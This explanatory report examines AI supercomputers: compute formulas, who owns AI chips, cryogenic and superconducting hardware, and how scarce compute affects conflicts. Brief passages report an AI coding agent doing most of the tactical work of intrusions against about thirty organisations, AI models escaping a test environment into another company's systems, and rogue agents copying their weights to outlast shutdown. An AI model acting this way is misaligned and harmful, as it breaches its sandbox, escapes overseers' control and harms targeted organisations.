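# Scarce supercomputers in AI conflicts: what concentrated computing power does for attack and defence

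## What is an AI supercomputer, and why would it matter in a conflict?

An AI supercomputer links thousands of specialised processors so that they can all work on one job. Companies use these machines to create artificial intelligence models and then to run them for customers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count computing power, or "compute", as one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Unlike the other two, compute is hardware. Anyone who gets hold of a data set or a program can copy it in minutes, but a chip that is busy with one user's work is unavailable to others, and its owner can refuse access to anyone.

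*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers. It included a system only if it stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time, so the threshold rises every year. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, drew about 300 megawatts (as much as 250,000 households) and contained roughly $7 billion of hardware. It did not need cryogenic cooling, which means cooling to about 77 kelvin (the temperature of liquid nitrogen) or below. The performance of leading machines was doubling every nine months, so that version of Colossus is now old, but its published figures are still useful for calculations.

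### AI chips and the links between them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies these numbers with others representing the input. Most of these multiplications are independent, so a chip that does many thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. The best-known AI chips are Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, a type of chip first developed for graphics. Pilz and colleagues looked for chips with circuits dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers, support for short number formats that trade precision for speed, and memory fast enough to keep those circuits supplied with data. Most of the chips in Colossus were Nvidia H100s, and analysts often express the computing power of other chips in "H100-equivalents".

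One chip is too small to train a large model because its memory cannot hold all the parameters and the work would take it thousands of years. Engineers therefore split the model across chips. They also give many copies of the model different batches of text and combine the corrections from every copy after each step. Both methods require the chips to exchange data constantly. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide by a non-profit research group, reports that with a high-quality network the speed of a machine grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. Unconnected chips are much less useful for training than the same chips networked in one hall. Training may not always need a single building, since Pilz and colleagues expect electricity shortages to push companies to spread training runs over several sites.

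### Training and inference

Training is the computation that creates a model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the machine compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's parameters, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes theirs an open-weight model, and others protect it from theft.

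Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces its output one token at a time, and each token requires a new pass through the parameters. An AI agent runs inference in a loop, using software tools and acting on the results. Letting a model work longer on a problem takes more inference, and researchers call the amount of computation used on a single task test-time compute.

Training a model takes vastly more computation than producing one answer, but a popular model produces a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, which is the running of trained models. They cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its load.

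### Three rules of thumb

Three short formulas give the size of machine that a task needs:

- operations to train a model ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- operations to run it ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token
- memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

The factors 2 and 6 are the numbers of operations per active parameter, per token, for a forward pass and for training. A forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which takes four more operations. As How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* sets out, the machine has to calculate at every layer how the error depends on the parameters and on the layer's inputs, the second so that it can carry on to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes two operations per parameter, which brings the total for training to six.

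The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The other sub-networks do no arithmetic for that token, but they still occupy memory, so the memory formula counts every parameter.

These are fairly good approximations. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, puts the usual range of the training factor at 5 to 8, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with size, still uses 6. The main omission is attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention requires more arithmetic as the text gets longer, but *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that for a large model it exceeds the rest of the training arithmetic only beyond about 64,000 tokens. EleutherAI also advises adding up to 20% to the memory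 estimate for running a model.

### Two worked examples

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model that had reached that size. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach it after training on about 170 trillion tokens.

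Dividing the performance of Colossus by its number of chips gives a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each. Real runs never reach the peak, as EleutherAI warns, so suppose that a chip delivers 40% of it, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 7,900 chip-years.

The training run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips but would take nearly eight years on 1,000, by which time the model would be obsolete.

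The second example concerns a model that already exists. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that it places only somewhat behind the best closed ones. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, stored in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

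or 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 1,400 divided by 80 is 17.5. One copy therefore needs at least 18 chips.

In practice, the requirement is a little higher. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the file, measured it at 1.56 terabytes, and ran the model on 32 H100s in four servers, at a rental price of $64 an hour. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that the whole model barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and that the slightly older B200 generation needs at least 16 chips. vLLM's configuration file, *Kimi K3* (2026), also has a set-up for two servers of H200s.

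At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, the copy would cost about $1,500 a day to run. The training run in the first example, at 69 million chip-hours, would cost about $139 million. A mid-sized company, a small ministry or a criminal group with some money could afford to run the copy. Far fewer could afford the training run, and fewer still could find 100,000 linked chips to rent.

Training also needs much more memory than inference. With the standard method that EleutherAI describes, each parameter takes about 16 bytes during training: two for the working copy, two for its latest correction, and twelve for records used to calculate later corrections. A model of Kimi K3's size would need about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 560 H100s, not counting intermediate results.

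A machine of 100,000 chips, divided into groups of 32, could hold 3,125 copies of Kimi K3, each working on many tasks at once. By the inference formula, generating one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so in the 29 days of the first example the same machine could in principle produce some 480 trillion tokens. Real systems produce far fewer, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 with the help of a small model that guesses several tokens ahead. If arithmetic were the only limit, the figure would be in the tens of thousands. Operators recover part of the difference by serving many users together, which works better on larger groups of linked chips. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends groups of 64 or more. An owner with few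 chips can therefore run the model, but pays more for each token than an owner with many.

A few servers can run one copy of a powerful AI model, but creating the model or running thousands of copies requires an AI supercomputer, which is rare.

### The argument from scarce machines to power

Several authors have concluded that these machines will decide who prevails in a conflict. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

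1. Powerful AI needs a great deal of compute.
2. Compute on that scale is scarce and in few hands.
3. More compute gives an advantage in conflict.
4. Rivals can neither get it soon nor do without it.

The best-known version is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips with uranium, which states needed for nuclear weapons and could keep from others. They expect capable AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, which would make a nation's power depend on how good its models are and how many chips it has to run them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) even proposes measuring national power in agentic AI in zettaFLOPS, units of 10²¹ operations a second.

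*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason why the quantity of computing power might matter. Suppose a breakthrough in cryptography would take half a dozen experts from different branches of mathematics. An AI system may have only a tiny fraction of their chance of success on any one attempt and still be worth using, because each attempt takes few resources and the system can make a great many. Progress is then limited by chips and electricity rather than by trained people. This reasoning assumes that someone can easily recognise a success and that the attempts are at least partly independent. If a thousand copies of a model all make the same mistake, the extra chips help little.

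The evidence on scarcity is clearer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Sastry and colleagues trace this concentration back to the chip factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, to make advanced chips.

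The sharpest objection comes from Gupta and Reddie (2026), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The LLM Mirage*, they deny that the danger of an AI system grows with the compute that went into it. They note that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, on small Nvidia boards with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. They also cite a Chinese data set for training software to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, a task that doesn't require a supercomputer.

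These cases refute the argument in its broadest form. Sastry and colleagues had already conceded that specialised military AI might escape any policy based on compute. But recognising a ship in a photograph is a narrow task, and success at it does not show that a small model could find an unknown flaw in an operating system or run a long intrusion. The first premise still holds for general-purpose models, so the argument applies only to conflicts where such models can do something that cheaper tools cannot.

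Gupta and Reddie also dispute the fourth premise, pointing out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules. But these were still AI chips, and the companies used them in large numbers, so the example shows less about doing without compute than about how hard it is to withhold. It matters which premise fails. If AI needed little compute, supercomputers would confer no special advantage. If rivals merely catch up, the owners of supercomputers still have a head start, and its value depends on whether they can do anything decisive before it ends.

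AI supercomputers could matter in three kinds of conflict, which roughly match the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues describe from rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. In conflicts between states, a government may own the supercomputers, direct the companies that own them, or use those companies' products. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the American developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers needed no supercomputer of their own because a company in a rival state was supplying the computing power.

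The second case is a criminal gang attacking a target such as a hospital or bank. The gang will not build a supercomputer like Colossus, so the important questions are how much computing power it can rent or steal and whether its target can afford more.

The third is conflict between people and rogue AI agents, systems that act on their own against the wishes of those responsible for them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski say those models should not be called rogue, and blame the people who had weakened the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Either way, such an agent runs on chips that someone else owns, and it stops if the owner switches it off, unless it has copied its weights to other machines with enough memory to hold them.

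## Do powerful AI systems need cryogenically cooled machines?

Powerful AI systems do not need cryogenically cooled machines. Today's largest AI clusters use air, water or other liquids to carry heat away, at temperatures far above the cryogenic range. Data centres typically aim to keep their halls between 18 and 27°C, according to Nareit's *quantum computing emerging as next demand layer for data centers*. In Business Standard's *Data centres turn to air cooling to ease India's water woes*, a manager at the cloud company OVHcloud describes a closed loop in which water picks up heat at the server, releases it in a cooling system and returns without evaporating. OVHcloud says this lets it fit about twice as many servers into the same space.

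Operators are spending heavily on liquid cooling because racks of AI chips produce more heat than air can remove. The Australian company AirTrunk has more than 20 megawatts of direct-to-chip liquid cooling at a campus in Malaysia. In October 2026 it committed $1 billion to liquid cooling at a 300-megawatt campus near Tokyo, with the first capacity due in January 2028, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*AirTrunk заливает миллиард долларов в жидкостное охлаждение под Токио*, 2026).

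Ordinary cooling uses little energy because heat flows by itself from hot things to cooler ones. A busy chip is hotter than the water that cools it, and the water is usually hotter than the air outdoors, so the operator mostly needs to power pumps and fans. Keeping a chip colder than its surroundings requires a refrigerator, which uses energy to move heat the other way. Cryogenic computing makes sense only if the cold improves the chip enough to justify the cost of refrigeration.

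### What cold does to a chip

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which improves in the cold in two main ways. First, the metal wires lose much of their resistance. The resistance of pure copper at 77 kelvin is about an eighth of its room-temperature value, though the very fine wires on a chip improve less because electrons also scatter off their surfaces.

Cooling also reduces the current that transistors leak when they are off. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor's gate voltage must change by at least 60 millivolts to change this current tenfold. This minimum is proportional to absolute temperature, so at 77 kelvin it is about 15 millivolts. A cold transistor can therefore switch off properly at a much lower operating voltage, if engineers redesign it to do so. The energy used by each switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a transistor running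 at a third of the voltage uses a ninth of the energy per switch.

Cooling to about 4 kelvin makes a different kind of circuit possible, called superconducting logic. Its wires are made of superconductors, which are metals and compounds that carry current with no resistance below a critical temperature. Instead of transistors, it uses Josephson junctions, each made of two layers of superconductor separated by a barrier a few nanometres thick or less.

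Electrons in a superconductor move in pairs that can tunnel through the barrier, so a small current crosses the junction without any voltage. If an incoming signal pushes the current above a critical value, the junction produces a brief voltage pulse. The pulse's height multiplied by its duration always equals the magnetic flux quantum, a physical constant of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds. A pulse one millivolt high therefore lasts about two picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

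The pulse can switch the next junction, which is how a signal travels through the circuit. When a junction in a superconducting ring switches, it can also let one quantum of magnetic flux into the ring. This sets up a current that keeps circulating, so the ring stores a bit. Although they rely on quantum physics, these are ordinary digital circuits that work with zeros and ones.

The Belgian research institute imec puts the energy of one switching event at 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. That is about 350 times the typical energy of thermal noise at 4.2 kelvin but only five times that at room temperature, where the noise would drown out the signal.

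### The price of removing heat

Thermodynamics sets a minimum price for refrigeration. Removing an amount of heat Q from a chip at temperature T_cold also removes an amount of entropy, Q/T_cold. Total entropy cannot fall, so the refrigerator has to deliver at least as much to the room at T_hot, which means releasing at least Q × T_hot/T_cold of heat there. The difference between the heat released and the heat removed is the work that someone has to supply:

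work per unit of heat = (T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold

From a room at 300 kelvin, this gives:

| Chip temperature | Hardware that works there | Minimum work per unit of heat |
|---|---|---|
| 77 K | CMOS chips in liquid nitrogen | 2.9 |
| 4.2 K | superconducting logic | 70 |
| 0.015 K | superconducting quantum computers | 20,000 |

Real refrigerators need several times more power than an ideal one. For its superconducting design, imec allows 500 kilowatts at room temperature to remove each kilowatt of heat from the cold end, about seven times the ideal. The chip therefore saves electricity only if it uses less than about 1/500 of the power of a competing chip that needs no cryogenic cooling.

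The target is much easier to reach at 77 kelvin. A perfect refrigerator uses 2.9 watts to remove each watt of heat from the chip, so the chip breaks even when its own power use falls by a factor of 3.9. If the refrigerator needs three times the ideal work, the factor is 9.7.

### Liquid nitrogen, from the ETA-10 to DARPA

In the 1980s, ETA Systems, a spin-off of the American computer maker Control Data, sold a supercomputer called the ETA-10, whose fastest models had their processor boards in liquid nitrogen. The boards carried CMOS chips, which were then cheap and economical to run but slow, and cooling them roughly doubled their speed. ETA delivered the first machine to Florida State University in 1987 and also sold smaller, air-cooled versions.

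Control Data closed the company in April 1989 after heavy losses. Unfinished software and weak sales contributed more to the closure than the nitrogen cooling, which worked. For years afterwards, chipmakers could increase speed at room temperature by shrinking the transistors, so there was no longer a good reason to pay for cryogenic cooling.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has looked at the economics again. Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, starts with a conventional 5-megawatt data centre that pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

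5,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 = $4.4 million a year.

The operator could spend the same sum on liquid nitrogen, let it boil off around the chips and release the gas. At $0.25 a kilogram, the money would buy about 18 million kilograms. Each kilogram absorbs 2 × 10⁵ joules as it boils, so a year's supply would remove about 3.5 × 10¹² joules, or a steady 111 kilowatts. To break even, the cold chips would have to do the work of the whole 5-megawatt site on 1/45 of the power. Joshi reports gains of more than tenfold for cold CMOS. He adds that the calculation leaves out heat leaking in from the surroundings, which would push the required gain above 45-fold.

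Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat takes 18 kilograms of nitrogen, which costs $4.50, or 45 times the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. This ratio is the same for a site of any size, but it would halve if nitrogen cost half as much.

It also reflects an expensive cooling method. A closed refrigerator that needs three times the ideal work would remove the same heat with 8.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost 87 cents. That lowers the target to about tenfold, close to the gain Joshi reports. Cold CMOS therefore seems to about break even on electricity, not counting the cost of the refrigerators. An operator would need another reason to use it, such as faster chips or more of them in the same space.

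At least one large operator, AirTrunk, is interested in cryogenic cooling. In September 2026 it signed a memorandum with Emergence Quantum, a company founded by former University of Sydney researchers, to study the technology for data centres, according to ServerNews' *AirTrunk и Emergence Quantum изучат криогенное охлаждение в ЦОД* (2026). The two companies argue that smaller transistors and the size of modern sites have changed the economics, and they plan to test this with technical and financial models. The memorandum does not commit either company to build anything. AirTrunk's billion dollars for ordinary liquid cooling followed three weeks later.

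### Superconducting AI chips on paper

Imec has made the boldest projection for a superconducting AI machine. In June 2024 it described a shoebox-sized stack of about 100 circuit boards that would perform 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The stack would give off one kilowatt of heat, so running and cooling it would take 500 kilowatts at room temperature.

Based on the figures for Colossus, 20 exaflops is the output of about 20,000 H100s, or a tenth of that machine as of March 2025. At their rated 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts. The projected stack would do about 28 times as much computation per watt, counting the power used to cool it. Its advantage over newer Nvidia chips would be smaller because they are more efficient than the H100.

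Imec had made only components, which were two layers of superconducting wires 50 nanometres wide, capacitors and Josephson junctions, all using a compound called niobium titanium nitride. The planned chips need 16 layers of wiring. Other groups had built simple superconducting processors that handled 8 or 16 bits at a time, but imec says the processes used to make them cannot reach the density that AI requires.

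In *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024), Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at imec then modelled how fast such a machine would train and run language models, comparing a board of 64 superconducting processors with 64 H100s. Each processor would run at 30 gigahertz and reach 2.45 petaflops, about two and a half times the peak of an H100. They estimated that the board would train three GPT-style models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as the H100s, and run three other models 9 to 11 times as fast.

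These results depend on a generous assumption about memory. A superconducting memory cell takes up 1.86 square micrometres, against 0.021 for its equivalent in a modern CMOS chip. Storing the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights in such cells would take about 21 square metres, or nearly 300 full-sized silicon wafers. Kundu and colleagues therefore keep the model in ordinary memory chips at 77 kelvin and connect these to the processors at 4 kelvin with thousands of copper wires. The power budget is one limit on the number of wires, and each wire also conducts heat from the warmer side to the colder one.

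In the baseline design, this link gives each processor 0.47 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. But when Kundu and colleagues compare their design with H100s, they assume 16 terabytes a second for each processor, 34 times the baseline.

The difference matters a great deal for generating text. In the model's figures for Llama-405B, an open-weight language model from Meta, the board needs 8.8 seconds to answer a batch of requests at 0.5 terabytes a second, and 0.52 seconds at 32 terabytes a second. In its baseline form, the cold board would read the weights about seven times more slowly than the H100s. Its advantage depends on a far better link between the parts at the two temperatures, which nobody has yet shown at this scale.

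The study also compares speed for equal numbers of processors. Kundu and colleagues leave a detailed account of power consumption to later work, so their results cannot confirm imec's efficiency figures.

Two scientists behind imec's programme, Anna and Quentin Herr, later helped found Snowcap Compute, an American start-up. It raised $23 million in June 2025 and planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later, according to Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*. The company expects about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips of 2025, counting the power used for cooling. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public report of a finished chip.

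### Superconducting chips that work

A superconducting AI chip did run real tasks in October 2026. Great Sky, a start-up founded by former researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made the chip for a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) describes three tests. (The "Super Intelligence" in the title is the US government's new name for AI in general.)

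In two of them, the chip sorted anomalies and predicted disruptions in data from DIII-D, a fusion reactor in San Diego, and kept up with a million measurements a second. In the third, it predicted an instability in data from a simulator. The chip differs greatly from imec's digital design. Business News This Week's *Great Sky's High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas* explains that it implements an analog neural network directly in its circuits and uses light for communication.

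The demonstration shows that a superconducting neural network can do useful work at high speed. It provides little evidence about language models, which need billions or trillions of weights. Ordinary electronics can also handle a million measurements a second. Programmable silicon chips at the CERN particle physics laboratory run small neural networks on 40 million events a second. The Brookhaven team also used recorded data rather than connecting the chip to a running reactor.

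According to ExecutiveGov (2026), a version with a network ten times larger should follow in early 2027, and the team plans to install it at DIII-D later that year. Great Sky's own date for the larger chip is December 2026.

Great Sky's commercial claims go much further. The company claims to process video more than a million times faster than conventional models on standard GPUs, and its chief executive promises machines that use less power than a house (Jones, 2026, *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*). Great Sky is still working on prototypes. On 1 December 2026, it announced a partnership with imec, which also invested in the company, to develop proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting circuits with CMOS (Photonics Online, *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*).

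A Chinese project shows how far a projection can go beyond a prototype. *Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of artificial neurons that send pulses to one another. The working core has a four-by-four grid of connections and 1,050 Josephson junctions. By comparison, a single unit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result takes about 8,000 junctions in imec's design. The core correctly classified four-pixel images and a small, standard set of flower measurements. The headline result, at least 144 times the efficiency of comparable CMOS chips, is a projection for larger networks.

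Superconducting digital logic also has a practical use outside AI. In March 2026 the American company SEEQC reported a chip of this kind that controlled five quantum bits from inside the refrigerator that held them.

### Why quantum computers need to be colder still

No company trains or runs its frontier models on quantum computers, the machines people usually picture in giant refrigerators. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of zero and one. They suit specialized calculations, including some that would break widely used encryption.

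The most common type, used by IBM and Google, has superconducting qubits. Microwave pulses of about 4 to 8 gigahertz switch such a qubit between zero and one, as PostQuantum's *Quantum Computing Modalities* explains. Heat can do the same. The energy of one microwave photon at these frequencies corresponds to a temperature of 0.2 to 0.4 kelvin, so the qubit has to be much colder than that. For a 5-gigahertz qubit in equilibrium with its surroundings, the ratio of the chance of finding it in state one to that of finding it in state zero is

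e^(−0.24/T), with T in kelvin.

At 0.1 kelvin this is about 9%, enough to ruin a calculation, and at 0.015 kelvin it is about one in ten million. In liquid helium at 4.2 kelvin, the qubit's state would be almost completely random, although superconducting logic works well at that temperature.

Engineers reach these temperatures with dilution refrigerators. *Large-Scale Cryogenics*, from the SQMS Center, a quantum research centre at the American physics laboratory Fermilab, describes how they work. Below about 0.87 kelvin, a mixture of two forms of helium, helium-3 and helium-4, separates into two layers. Helium-3 absorbs heat as it passes from one layer into the other, and pumps circulate it in a closed loop. The commercial models used in research have a few tens of litres of cold space and remove only microwatts of heat at 0.01 kelvin.

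With so little cooling power, even the heat that enters through the wiring is a problem. Each qubit usually has its own line to electronics at room temperature. Researchers at HRL Laboratories, an American company that IBM agreed to buy in July 2026, moved the electronics into a 4-kelvin zone of the refrigerator. They connected them to the qubits with a superconducting ribbon of 296 lines, as Herald Business' *The wires, not the qubits, were holding quantum computers back* reports. The ribbon carries less than 10 microwatts of heat.

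IBM is also building bigger refrigerators. In August 2026 it joined two modules, together more than eight feet tall and eight feet wide, and cooled them below 0.015 kelvin. *IBM's Quantum Fridge Breakthrough* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that each module has up to 12 times the wiring space of IBM's most widely used systems and that more modules can be added alongside. IBM wants to link processors across the modules and to deliver Starling, a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits, in 2029. It has not yet built the computer that the refrigerators are meant to cool.

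Some quantum machines need far less equipment. The Australian start-up Diraq makes qubits in silicon, and Equinix (2026) announced that an eight-qubit Diraq system with built-in cooling would go into a shared data centre in Sydney. The system draws less than 20 kilowatts, according to AFP's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder*. By contrast, *Brisbane Quantum Computing Megaproject Moves Forward* (Della Bosca, 2025) reports that the engineering company Linde will build one of the largest cryogenic plants ever designed for quantum computing at the Brisbane site of PsiQuantum, which computes with light.

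### Would cold AI machines be scarcer or more widespread?

If superconducting AI chips succeed, they could be harder to get than today's chips, or they could let many more organisations own a powerful machine.

Helium supply is an obvious concern because helium is a by-product of natural gas in a small number of countries, chiefly the United States and Qatar, and has run short several times. But a closed refrigerator circulates the same helium for years, so the owner only has to fill it once and replace what leaks. Helium-3 is much scarcer. Most of it comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that a few states produce for nuclear weapons. This scarcity could limit the number of dilution refrigerators, and so of quantum computers. Superconducting AI chips at 4 kelvin need only ordinary helium, and CMOS chips at 77 kelvin can use nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

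Refrigeration plant is a more serious obstacle. One of imec's stacks would need a kilowatt of cooling at about 4 kelvin, more than the 625 watts Fermilab gets from a plant that once served one of its large particle detectors. Much bigger plants exist, such as the eight 18-kilowatt ones that cool CERN's main accelerator. But few companies can build such equipment, and its owner depends on it completely because a superconducting chip stops working as soon as it gets too warm. IBM's modules took almost five days to reach 4 kelvin.

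Fabrication could keep superconducting machines scarce, but it may not. The barrier in a Josephson junction has to be extremely even, because a variation of a tenth of a nanometre can change the critical current by a few per cent, according to Dataweek's *Material challenges for superconducting quantum chips* (2026). Few factories have experience with this, and Snowcap says that key ingredients of niobium titanium nitride come from Brazil and Canada. However, the American chipmaker SkyWater now offers a superconducting production process to outside customers, according to Evertiq's *SkyWater partners with Qolab to advance superconducting technology* (2026).

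The planned AI chips also need less advanced lithography. Kundu and colleagues specify the older technology, which uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so making the chips would not require ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. China already has many of the older machines, so a successful superconducting chip could weaken one of the tightest controls on who makes AI hardware.

The best argument for wider ownership is that superconducting machines could use much less electricity. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel who led the investment in Snowcap, says that the supply of power limits many data centres today. According to imec, superconducting systems start to beat conventional ones at tens to hundreds of petaflops, the equivalent of tens to hundreds of H100s. A university or a mid-sized company could use a machine of that size. If the projections hold, ten stacks together drawing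 5 megawatts would match the Colossus of March 2025, which drew 300 megawatts.

But the owner of a 300-megawatt site could buy the same technology and install 600 stacks. Many more organisations would then have what only the leader had in 2025, but the leader would still be 60 times ahead of anyone with 5 megawatts. Efficient chips give more organisations access to a given level of AI, and they narrow the gap between the largest owners and everyone else only if something other than electricity, such as chip supply, limits how much the largest owners can install.

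## How scarce is AI computing power, and who holds it?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centres and models. Many of the public figures on who owns computing power are based on its estimates. Google owned about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI calculated that the five "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

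Governments once held a larger share of AI computing power. Private companies held 40% of the world's capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's count of known clusters, which builds on the catalogue of Pilz and colleagues. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold. When Summit, a machine at an American government laboratory, was among the leaders, the state could use its own computer to work on a military problem. Today it would mostly have to buy time from companies or compel them to provide it.

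### Owners and users

Chipmakers do not publish full lists of who bought what, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the chips. It converts the chipmakers' revenue into numbers of chips and divides these among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Since many of the inputs are uncertain, it repeats the calculation with different values and reports the median. It then expresses each chip in H100-equivalents by comparing peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s.

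Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so they hardly appear in the ownership figures, and Epoch estimated their use separately and more tentatively. OpenAI disclosed that its rented data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch converts the 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That was 11% of the roughly 16 million running at the time if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 14% of 12 million if they take six.

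Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The five best-equipped developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips. The rest ran other companies' models, open-weight models, and systems that choose adverts and videos for social media feeds. In an emergency, a company could switch some of these chips from its advertising systems to running agents.

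The reserve may not last, because OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the world's computing power and theirs kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

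Anthropic rents computing power from a competitor. In May 2026 it took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI (Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*). With part of the newer Colossus 2 included, the deal could cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. Epoch estimates the cost of building all of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion. A company that pays this much has few alternatives, and Anthropic now depends on a rival to keep the machine running.

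### The split between countries

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, the United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips made in China. Their combined share of about 82% is lower than the 90% that Woodward and Rogoyski give.

Woodward and Rogoyski's figure covers the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, while Epoch's covers AI chips of every kind. An older analysis of large clusters, which NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* attributes to Epoch, also puts the combined US and Chinese share at about 90%, with 75% in the United States and 14 to 15% in China. The European Union had less than 5%. The customs-based split is probably the better guide to total AI computing power because it also includes chips in smaller installations.

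The American share of new computing power rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

Single sites show the gap more clearly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceXAI's newer site, in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000, or about 7% of that. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, at roughly 130,000. As Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes, Epoch's researchers counted and measured Horinger's cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred the site's electrical power from that. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site holds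 about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

### What the figures leave out

Epoch's ownership data exclude chips smuggled into China, which may be a large omission. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. One method started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that buyers allegedly diverted, according to indictments and press investigations, and scaled this up for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales. The results overlap, but the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because the detection rate could be anything from 10% to 80%. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

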